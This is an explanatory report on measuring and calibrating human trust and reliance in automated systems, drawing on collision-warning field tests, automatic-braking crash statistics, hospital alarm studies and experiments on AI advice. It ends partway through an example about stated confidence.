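To tell whether someone's trust in a system is calibrated, researchers have to measure both that trust and how well the system performs where the person uses it. Suppose a driver rates her trust in her collision warning at 6 out of 7. That may be about right if the warning catches nearly every danger, but if it often fails in the rain she drives through every day, she trusts it too much.

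Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, propose fixed limits for undertrust and overtrust that don't account for how well a system works. On a nine-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, an average of 2.30 or less is undertrust, 3.61 or more is overtrust, and anything between is adequate. They derived these limits from 938 people who watched short videos about police facial recognition or biometric payments and then described their own trust. "I trust it completely" counted as a sign of overtrust. The limits would be the same for a payment system that never failed and one that failed every tenth time. Beltrão and colleagues warn that the ranges need interpreting in context, but "high trust" would be a better label than "overtrust" for the top range.

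### What trust questionnaires measure

In their review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) report that researchers most often make up their own questions about trust. When researchers use a questionnaire with a cited source, it is most often the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe how they developed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Seven students of linguistics or English helped choose words related to trust, and 120 people rated how closely 96 of those words were related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people then compared the 30 most relevant words in pairs, and 10 of these people did so with machines in mind. Jian and colleagues sorted the words into 12 groups by similarity and wrote one statement for each.

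People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven are meant to express trust, such as "The system is dependable". The method used to develop the scale was more systematic than inventing questions, but the participants judged words rather than the finished statements, and none of them had to use a machine. One of the trust statements is "I am familiar with the system", so a driver who knows from long experience that her warning is poor gets a higher trust score because of that familiarity. Many researchers reverse the five distrust answers and average all twelve. Someone who answers 7 to everything then scores 4.5, above the midpoint of 4.

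Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original questionnaire skews answers towards positive ratings. The order of the statements is a plausible cause, because people answer all five about distrust before any about trust. Shuffling the statements is an easy precaution. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment with a weather aid for pilots, the distribution of scores was not unusually skewed. This is only slightly reassuring, because a bias that raised everybody's score equally would not change the shape of the distribution. Such a bias would matter little when comparing two warnings, but it could make trust in a single warning look too high.

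Researchers also disagree about whether the questionnaire measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because people rarely linked the same word to both. This is evidence about what the words mean, but it may not settle how people feel about a particular system. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, had 1,485 people watch chatbots or self-driving cars behave well and badly, and found that the answers fitted two factors better than one. They recommend separate scores for trust and distrust, because a single score can be the same for a new user with no opinion yet and one whom the system has let down.

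*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also reports two factors, but notes that they may only reflect the positive and negative wording. The two-factor version did not fit very well either. Even after Scharowski and colleagues dropped the statements about wariness and familiarity, it fitted adequately in only one of their four scenarios. An eight-item questionnaire for AI by Hoffman and colleagues did better, fitting a single factor in all four.

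Even eight items are too many to ask every few minutes. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore tests a three-statement version of Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, covering confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. The short version distinguished good assistants from bad ones, and predicted people's intention to use them about as well as the full one did. But the participants only read descriptions of the assistants and said what they would do. They answered the questions about trust and intention in the same survey, so their trust scores probably predicted intention better than they would predict real behaviour.

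Holthausen's *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* offers a questionnaire about trust in an automated car in a particular situation. This suits systems that work better on some roads or in some weather than others.

These scores can't be compared directly with performance, because a 6 out of 7 doesn't mean that a driver expects the system to be right six times in seven. It helps to ask for a number as well, such as "Of the next 100 alarms you hear in town, how many will be real?" Researchers can then check the answer against a count, which they should do separately for each condition. Suppose 50 of every 100 alarms are real in town and 10 of every 100 on the motorway, and a driver guesses 30 for both. If she hears equally many alarms in each place, her average guess matches the overall rate, even though it is 20 too low in town and 20 too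 high on the motorway.

### What behaviour can be confused with

Researchers can also infer trust from what people do, but each of the common measures has other possible explanations:

| Measure | Apparent sign of trust | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | The driver brakes for most alarms | She can see the danger herself, or braking is no trouble |
| Reliance on silence | She brakes late when no alarm sounds | She is busy or tired, or the danger is hard to see |
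| Reaction time | She brakes soon after an alarm | She was about to brake anyway |
| Glances | She seldom checks the road | Another task is taking up her attention |
| Overrides | She rarely takes over or switches the system off | She doesn't know how, or has no time |

A visible danger is the easiest of these to deal with, because researchers can show the same event to drivers who get no alarm. If 90% of drivers brake with the alarm and 70% brake without it, the alarm accounts for only about 20 percentage points of the 90% compliance rate. False alarms on an empty road are even more informative, because drivers have nothing else to brake for. But each one may lower the trust that researchers are trying to measure, so they should use few and put them late in the experiment.

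Workload is harder to rule out because it can either slow or speed a driver's response. A busy driver may respond slowly to an alarm that she trusts completely, or brake at once because she has no time to check. Researchers can test for this by playing an occasional tone unrelated to the warning and asking drivers to press a button when they hear it. If a driver is as slow to respond to the tone as to the alarm, workload is a better explanation than distrust.

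### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two people use it:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Agreement with the aid | 90% | 76% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 88 |

User A agrees with the aid more often, but user B makes better decisions. A makes 82 correct decisions by following 76 right recommendations and rejecting 6 wrong ones. That is only two more than she would get right by following every recommendation. The totals assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, as it does when there are only two options.

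Two separate rates show where each user goes wrong:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

A's over-reliance rate is 14/20, or 70%, and her under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. B's rates are 20% and 10%. Judging a user requires both rates, because someone who follows all of the system's advice has an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of 100%.

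A user who agrees with this aid 80% of the time, to match its accuracy, is not necessarily well calibrated. If they follow a random 80 of 100 recommendations, they will on average follow 64 right ones and reject 4 wrong ones. That makes 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if they had followed every recommendation. Matching agreement to accuracy in this way is the same mistake as probability matching with alarms.

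With more than two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation doesn't guarantee the right answer. If people who reject a wrong recommendation then choose the right answer with probability q, A makes 76 + 6q correct decisions and B makes 72 + 16q, so B is better only if q is above 0.4. On a question with ten possible answers, a person who can spot a bad recommendation but has to guess the alternative would do better to behave like A.

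The two kinds of error may also do different amounts of harm. If rejecting a right recommendation is more than 2.5 times as harmful as following a wrong one, A is again the better user. If ignoring a real danger is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, as assumed earlier for a collision warning, a high over-reliance rate can be sensible.

Agreement with an aid doesn't show that it changed anybody's mind, since people may have reached the same answer without it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment that recorded answers before and after the aid's advice. In each of 40 trials, 75 people tried to recognise an image they had seen before, saw an automated recommendation, gave a final answer and then rated their trust. With both answers, researchers can count only the cases in which the recommendation contradicted the first answer.

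Suppose user A had already chosen the same answer as the aid in 60 of the 80 cases where the aid was right and 4 of the 20 where it was wrong. She then rejected 4 of the 20 right recommendations that contradicted her, so her under-reliance rate is 20% instead of 5%. In the other 16 cases where the aid was wrong, she gave up a right answer 10 times, so her over-reliance rate is 63% instead of 70%. Asking for a first answer may make people cling to it. The method also can't be used for a collision warning, because nobody can ask a driver for her first answer before the alarm sounds.

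Over-reliance on good systems is hard to measure because they are seldom wrong. Even with 20 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for B's rate of 20% runs from about 6% to 44%. An aid that is right 99% of the time would have to make about 2,000 recommendations to make 20 errors. Researchers can plant errors instead, but then people are using a less accurate system than the real one.

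### A measurement procedure

A simulator study of a warning or an advice system could combine these measures as follows:

1. Count the system's right and wrong outputs in each condition before anyone rates it. For a warning, include the silences.
2. Give some participants the same events without the system, to find out what people do unaided.
3. Ask for a short trust rating and a numerical estimate for each condition, before first use and at several points afterwards.
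4. Record which right and wrong outputs people follow, and calculate both reliance rates.
5. Make the system worse partway through without announcing it. Jian and colleagues proposed this as a test of their questionnaire, since people should then both rely on the system less and rate it lower.
6. Compare people's estimates with the counts, and their behaviour with the best policy for those odds and costs.

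The last comparison helps find the cause of a problem. If drivers know that 9% of alarms are real but still don't brake, correcting their estimate won't help. They may have misjudged how much harm a miss does, or the alarm may sound too late for them to respond.

### Estimating the gap while people work

Some researchers want the system itself to detect misplaced trust and step in. A simple method is to estimate trust and trustworthiness on the same scale from 0 to 1 and subtract:

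gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

A gap above a set threshold counts as overtrust, and a gap below the negative of that threshold counts as undertrust. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that calculates this gap after every exchange. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, and 144 steps were recorded. The trust estimate depended mostly on whether participants accepted each answer, and partly on their ratings. To estimate trustworthiness, an observer labelled events, judged how serious they were, and planted flaws without telling the participants.

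One participant in the legal group started with an estimated trust of 0.658, while the chatbot started at 0.925, so the system classified the participant as undertrusting before the conversation had begun. The chatbot's figure was the underlying language model's score on a general benchmark, which indicates little about legal work. The participant's figure came from questionnaire answers rescaled from 1–7 to 0–1, so matching the chatbot would have required an average answer of 6.55 out of 7. All 15 sessions began in apparent undertrust for this reason. Ding and colleagues also failed to reverse the scores on privacy concerns, so people who worried more about privacy received a higher trust score.

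Later in the same session, two planted flaws lowered the chatbot's score to 0.492 while the participant's trust was 0.876. The observer had recorded the second flaw before the participant could see the answer, which may be why the gap looks like serious overtrust. One step later, trust had fallen to 0.650.

The experiment shows that software can maintain both estimates during a session and record them well enough for researchers to retrace it. It does not validate either estimate, or show that 0.7 means the same thing in both, as subtracting one from the other assumes. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose the evidence weights because those weights gave plausible results in a pilot. Their thresholds would have called for action at 103 of the 144 steps, far too often to be useful.

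The experiment also doesn't show that the chatbot's interventions improve calibration. Correcting a flawed answer narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness score in all six cases of apparent overtrust, but every correction also raised that score, which narrows the gap even if the user's trust stays the same. Ding and colleagues suggest basing the starting score on similar tasks, or making no diagnosis until there is enough evidence. That would at least prevent the system from telling new users that they trust it too little.

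### Is trust the right target?

Acceptance of answers has about 85% of the weight in CRiDiT's trust estimate, so the gap largely measures reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, see this as a general problem. Researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas, yet often measure both by how often people follow an AI's predictions. A study that does this can't show whether trust affects reliance, because it has only measured reliance.

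Researchers can ask people about trust, observe reliance separately, and label each measure accordingly. If the aim is to prevent crashes, reliance matters more, and researchers may not need a trust score. Trust ratings are still useful for explaining behaviour. For example, a driver who ignores alarms because she thinks they are false needs a different remedy from one who can't hear them over the radio.

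More fundamentally, Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust may be the wrong goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask somebody with more experience. Calibration assumes that there is a right answer to check the advice against and that the goals and options are already settled, but in many real decisions the hard part is working out what they are.

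The ordinary account of trust covers part of this example. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but the hiker relied on it for safety, a failure of what Lee and See call functional specificity. A researcher could detect the mistake by asking her what she expected the tool to be right about. But asking her doesn't help if nobody can say, even afterwards, what a right answer would have been.

Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They consider the reply that calibration only needs a better mathematical basis, such as a 2024 framework by Ziyang Guo and colleagues that compares people's reliance with an optimal benchmark. They answer that such a benchmark requires a settled problem and known losses from wrong decisions.

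A collision warning comes close to meeting those conditions. People disagree about what counts as a danger, but they can choose a definition, count the outcomes and check how the results change under another definition. Somebody who asks an AI whether to change careers may never learn how the other choice would have turned out, so an over-reliance rate for that kind of advice would have no clear meaning.

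## Checking how warnings work in everyday use

Most of the experiments so far lasted an hour or two, and the drivers knew they were being watched. An owner drives for years, may hear an alarm only every few hours, and can switch the warning off. Records kept after the car goes on sale are therefore needed to find out whether an owner's reliance still fits the system's performance.

### What to record

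For a collision warning, the most useful records are:

- alarms per 100 miles, for each type of road, weather and alarm setting
- the share of alarms that drivers judge useful when they review a sample soon afterwards
- the share of alarms that drivers respond to, with real dangers counted separately
- the time from the alarm to braking, and how often the driver had already braked
- the share of driving time with the warning switched off

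Researchers should also track each figure over weeks of use, following the same drivers throughout. Suppose 80 drivers respond to 90% of true alarms and 20 annoyed drivers respond to 40%, for an average of 80%. If the annoyed drivers switch the warning off, the average rises to 90%, although the remaining drivers respond just as they did before.

To help find missed dangers, the car could also save data whenever the driver brakes very hard and no alarm has sounded.

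### Two American field tests

The early test with 66 drivers used a warning system built by General Motors (GM) and Delphi. Najm, Stearns and colleagues (2006) evaluated it independently for the US Department of Transportation in *Evaluation of an Automotive Rear-End Collision Avoidance System*. The drivers came from three age groups, with equal numbers of men and women, and shared 10 cars. The evaluators recorded their driving, had them rate video clips of alerts, and asked how often they couldn't identify the cause of an alert. The drivers covered 49,000 miles in total and received about one warning per 100 miles, or about seven each. Seven warnings are enough for a driver to form an opinion of the system, but too few to show whether responses weaken with long use.

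A later and much larger GM study, *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016), collected data remotely from 1,958 owners of Chevrolets and Cadillacs for about a year. The owners could choose between three alert timings or turn the alert off. When it was off, the car still recorded when the earliest setting would have given an alert.

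| Setting | Share of driving time | Median crash alerts per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Far (earliest) | 58.7% | 1.1 |
| Medium | 17.2% | 0.75 |
| Near (latest) | 15.1% | 0.54 |
| Off | 9.0% | 1.3 (silent) |

These figures exclude separate alerts for following too closely, of which there were about eight per 100 miles on the earliest setting.

Drivers generally started with the earliest warning setting, tried others and then went back to it, so a failure to adjust the controls is unlikely to explain their choice. This supports Abe and Richardson's finding that drivers trust early alarms more.

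The kind of signal seems to affect whether people leave a warning on. Flannagan and colleagues report in their summary that the collision alert was off 17% of the time for Chevrolet drivers, who had only beeps, and 6% of the time for Cadillac drivers who chose a vibrating seat. A table in the same report gives 15.7% and 2.5% instead. The difference is large either way, though Chevrolet and Cadillac owners may differ in other ways.

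Drivers kept the lane departure warning off much more of the time than the crash alert. It was off 71% of the time when it used beeps and 38% when it vibrated the seat. When on, it gave a median of 37 alerts per 100 miles, over 30 times as many as the crash alert. Drivers likely kept it off because the alerts annoyed them, but they may also think that drifting over a line is less dangerous than closing on another car.

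### Did owners ignore the alerts?

Flannagan and colleagues sorted the crash alerts by what the car's camera detected in the four seconds after each alert. They counted a driver as not responding if she didn't brake between 0.4 and 3 seconds after the alert.

| Vehicle ahead | Share of alerts | Drivers who didn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 19% | 19% |
| Stopped | 0.4% | 24% |
| Slower but not braking, or speeding up | 31% | 54% |
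| Oncoming (a false alert) | 2% | 66% |
| No longer detected | 47% | 81% |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives an overall non-response rate of about 60%. Drivers braked for about four in five alerts when the car ahead was slowing and mostly did not brake when the situation resolved itself, so the overall rate alone would misleadingly suggest a severe cry-wolf effect.

The alerts may have contributed little to this, since drivers can see a car slowing. With a slowing or stopped vehicle ahead, drivers who had the alert off braked only 0.07 seconds later than those on the earliest setting. Drivers chose their own settings, so the alert may not have caused even this small difference. However, the analysis left out anyone who took more than three seconds to brake, and warnings are meant for distracted drivers who look up very late. In the Iowa simulator, a late warning barely changed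 the average response but halved collisions.

Crash alerts became less frequent as owners drove more miles, and they declined faster with the alert on than with it off. Braking times did not change significantly with mileage. Flannagan and colleagues found no substantial evidence that drivers had adapted in harmful ways, which eases the concern that a cry-wolf effect would develop over a year. But they had no video of the drivers, so they couldn't tell whether people looked at their phones more.

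Drivers hear alerts far more often in simulators than on the road. At an average of 40 mph, 1.1 alerts per 100 miles is about one every two and a quarter hours. The Iowa drivers heard one every ten minutes, Abe and colleagues' drivers about one every three minutes, and two of Lees and Lee's groups one every 95 seconds. A GM owner who drove for an hour a day would need more than five weeks to hear the 17 alarms that Lees and Lee fitted into 27 minutes. Alarms on the road are therefore more surprising, and drivers have far longer to forget the last one.

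### Do cars with warnings crash less?

Crashes are so rare that most field tests can't detect whether warnings affect them. FleetOwner's *NHTSA study collision avoidance systems can reduce crashes* describes a year-long test of 150 trucks that covered over 3 million miles. Researchers sampled 6,000 activations of the trucks' warning and braking systems and found none associated with a collision. Because this result doesn't show how many collisions the systems prevented, researchers use police reports on very large numbers of vehicles.

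The best-known evidence on warnings alone comes from Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), she compared cars that had these optional systems with the same models without them. Warning alone reduced the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front by 27%, and warning with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% with warning alone and 56% with braking added. Braking may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems came on different models. A 27% reduction is substantial for a system that only makes a noise or shows a light, but it is well below the 81% reduction with early warnings at Iowa.

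The newest large American estimates come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police reports from 16 states. Automatic braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49.1%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%. The reduction was smaller for fatal or serious crashes, at 41.8%, perhaps because many involve high speeds or impaired drivers.

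All the cars with automatic braking also had a collision warning. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) explains that too few newer models had only a warning to justify analysing them separately. So these results can't show how much of the benefit comes from drivers responding to the warning.

### How the comparison works, and what could bias it

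Cars with automatic braking may cover more miles than cars without it, or drive on busier roads. PARTS allows for this by counting how often each group is hit from behind. A car's own warning and brakes should have little effect on that, so it serves as a measure of exposure to traffic. The calculation is

reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, with braking) / (striking / struck, without braking)

Counts in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) make it possible to try a rough version by hand:

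| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 103,000 | 278,000 |
| Without | 392,000 | 456,000 |

The ratios are 0.37 and 0.86, a reduction of 57%. The published estimate is lower, at 49%, mainly because it adjusts for differences between the groups, such as the driver's age and the model year. New cars tend to crash less and are also more likely to have automatic braking, so some of the reduction in the raw comparison comes from the cars being newer.

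The method may overstate the reduction in crashes. A car that brakes suddenly by itself may be more likely to be hit from behind, which would make the measure of exposure too high. Cicchino found that cars with warning and braking were hit from behind 20% more often. If the same were true of the PARTS cars, the real reduction would be about 39% instead of 49%.

Other methods don't depend on counting these crashes. A study described in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* measured exposure by individual vehicles' mileage in two classes of vehicle. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that the study estimated a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the usual method. F&I and Showroom's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports that IIHS found a 43% reduction for pickups when it counted crashes per registered vehicle per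 year. These results suggest that the bias is fairly small.

Another bias lowers the estimate, because the records show what equipment each car had when it left the factory, not whether the system was on. If drivers had it off 9% of the time, as with GM's alert, and it had no effect while off, a 49% average reduction would mean a reduction of about 54% while it was on. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with safety equipment, and no analysis of police reports can fully correct for that.

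A system can also work less well in some conditions than it does on average. Applying the same rough calculation to the 2026 counts gives a reduction of 58% on dry roads but only 25% on snow or slush and 22% on ice. These figures are unadjusted, and PARTS presents its comparison as a guide to further research rather than a measure of effectiveness. But a large difference is plausible, because cars have less grip when braking in winter and their sensors may detect less.

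### What automatic braking changes

Automatic braking makes it less harmful to ignore a real alarm, because the car may stop anyway. In the earlier example, it was worthwhile for the driver to brake when the chance of danger was above 1%. If automatic braking prevents half of the harm from ignored alarms, that limit rises to about 2%. The best threshold for the warning also doubles, so a designer can make the warning slightly less sensitive.

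Automatic braking needs a much stricter threshold than the warning, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, while a needless beep is a nuisance. The warning should therefore come first, while the evidence is still uncertain and the driver has time to look. Some cars also add force when the driver brakes too gently after a warning, so the car can still stop in time.

Automatic braking is a poor backup for a missed alarm because the warning and the brakes often use the same sensors. If these don't detect the car ahead, neither system will act, and a driver who looks at her phone because she expects the car to brake will have no automated protection.

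### The US standard and its proposed delay

In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires collision warning and automatic braking on most new light vehicles by 1 September 2029. The systems have to work at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*), which is much more demanding than requiring only that vehicles have the equipment.

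On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate to 1 September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light, and that the technology has progressed less than expected. The agency has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The proposal would also set out how to check that a system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver.

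Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that the 2024 rule already gave the industry more than five years to comply, and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. It also cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule will save hundreds of lives a year.

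The 90% figure means that most buyers will get today's systems, which already prevent about half of these crashes, whatever the deadline. It doesn't refute NHTSA's argument, however, because a car can have automatic braking and still fail the new tests. The delay would mainly postpone the extra protection at high speed and at night. Whether it is justified depends largely on how often a system tuned to pass the tests would brake unnecessarily, and the agency is still collecting that evidence. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule.

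### Drift with partial automation

A collision warning is silent for hours, while partial automation steers and controls speed continuously under the driver's supervision. The driver therefore has much more experience of partial automation working, and more opportunity to become complacent.

Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for four weeks in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). Ten of them drove a Volvo that could keep itself centred in its lane. By the end, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using this feature, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. The sample was very small, and the drivers may have chosen easy stretches of road for using their phones. Still, a one-afternoon test would not have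 shown this change.

Carmakers try to limit this drift with attention reminders. In 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for about a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Drivers usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the steering wheel. Over the month, they let fewer reminders escalate, but they also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else.

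By the usual measures, compliance with the reminders improved each week because the drivers had learned that they could satisfy the system by moving the wheel without looking at the road. A reminder based on where the driver is looking would be harder for an inattentive driver to satisfy.

### Overrides in hospitals

Hospitals have far too many alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded alarms for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 89% were false. Staff who hear too many alarms become slow to respond, turn the volume down or stop noticing them, which is usually called alarm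 fatigue.

Prescribing software also interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, drug interactions and doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Like the finding that drivers didn't brake for 60% of GM alerts, these rates don't show how many responses were wrong.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined how often doctors overrode alerts and whether the overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers who checked a sample judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney-related overrides.

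The two kinds of alert therefore needed different fixes, even though doctors overrode them at almost the same rate. Doctors were right to dismiss the allergy alerts, so those mostly needed better targeting. The kidney alerts were usually worth following, so the hospital needed to find out why doctors rejected them. A hospital that looked only at override rates might have cut back both.

### Signs of overtrust and undertrust

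The same caution applies to a car's records. Each sign below has an innocent explanation that somebody should rule out before changing the system.

| Sign in the records | Check first | If the sign is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Overtrust** | | |
| Drivers brake later than they used to when no alarm sounds | Has traffic or weather changed? | Remind drivers what the system misses, in the conditions where it misses it |
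| Looks away from the road get longer each week | Do they happen only when the car is stationary? | Give reminders sooner, and base them on gaze |
| Drivers increasingly leave the stopping to the automatic brakes | Did the warning leave them time to brake? | Explain the limits of the brakes; if the warning was late, move it earlier |
| **Undertrust** | | |
| Drivers respond more slowly to true alarms | Were they already braking or watching the danger? | Find and remove the commonest causes of false alarms |
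| Many drivers switch the warning off | Is it the sound or the number of alarms that annoys them? | Offer a gentler signal or a later setting |
| Drivers reject alarms that reviewers judge correct | Could the driver see something the reviewers couldn't? | Show the reason for the alarm |

Carmakers can often make these corrections with a software update. If they send it to a randomly chosen half of the cars first, they can compare the two halves in the same months and on the same roads. Without that comparison, a fall in alarms after a March update might be due to melting snow rather than the update.

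## Calibrating reliance on advice from AI

A collision warning may sound once in two hours of driving, but an AI system gives an answer every time someone asks it for a diagnosis, a price or a travel plan. Much of the reasoning about alarms still applies to AI advice, including weighing the chance of each kind of mistake against the harm it would do.

Unlike a warning system, which stays silent when it detects no problem, an AI assistant usually gives advice in every case, so the person has to decide each time whether to rely on it. A wrong answer can also look just like a right one, whereas a false alarm on an empty road is obvious. The same assistant may be excellent at one task and poor at the next, and an update can suddenly change how well it performs.

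### Telling lay users about a model's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested how much an introduction can help people with no medical training. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction most. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

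Before participants started, one group saw no examples of the AI's predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident ones and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot. This group rated individual predictions differently from the group that saw no examples. Their scores on a general trust questionnaire at the end did not differ significantly, after the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust AI and a few other differences.

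Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. That is unsurprising, because nobody told the participants which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the system's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. The larger figure may be an artefact. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, people who saw the system get 70% of cases right would look perfectly calibrated, and people who saw it get 50% right would look 20 points too trusting, even though the cases had not affected anyone's trust. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

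### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people rely on one assistant for several tasks. They had 240 Americans use a simulated assistant to find grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of ten trials per task, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

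People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks, and someone who has seen it fail badly at one has some reason to doubt it at another.

People were also slow to correct their estimates within a task. The researchers compared each change with what Bayes' theorem requires:

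change = (outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far. n₀ expresses how firmly the person holds her starting belief as a number of imaginary earlier answers. This update rule is Guo and Yang's tally with equal weights for successes and failures. In an invented example, someone who starts at 80% with n₀ = 9 and sees a wrong first answer should lower her estimate by 0.8/10, or 8 percentage points. The participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the rule requires, so she would lower hers by about 4 points.

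As in Lee and Moray's juice plant experiment, people in this study weighed their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. In the study's joint model, the odds of handing a question to the AI rose by about 21% when a person's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and fell by about 14% when their self-confidence was 10 points higher.

An accuracy of 30% is far too low for a current model on everyday grammar. Biswas and colleagues chose the three accuracy levels to be easy to tell apart, not to match real systems, so the experiment is better evidence of how people learn than of how much they misjudge today's assistants.

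### When an AI exposes a human adviser's mistake

People also receive AI advice indirectly, through professionals who use it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people each played a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, an AI tool found it when the adviser called on it, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Every version ended with a valid schedule.

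Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser calls on the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Mistakes lowered trust in the human adviser on every measure, but trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught them. Kim and colleagues conclude that trust does not shift from the person to the AI when the AI visibly corrects the person.

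The results are less clear on whether the AI protects the adviser. Willingness to return fell by about 2.0 points without AI and 0.6 with automatic monitoring. The effect of mistakes on trust did not differ significantly between the versions, but each group had only 22 to 29 people. The researchers' Bayesian tests favour no effect, but they compared the two AI versions with each other, not with the adviser alone.

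It is also unclear whether anybody's trust was miscalibrated. The adviser had missed something, and the participants had seen the AI catch at most one mistake, which is very little evidence of how often it is right. Still, professionals may be reluctant to use such a tool in front of clients if clients blame them for the mistakes it catches.

### Reading a stated confidence

Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, which gives the user a reason to accept some answers and check others. This works only if the stated confidence matches the system's accuracy and the user reads it correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI answers 100 questions at each of three confidence levels, and that a user working alone is right 70% of the time at every level:

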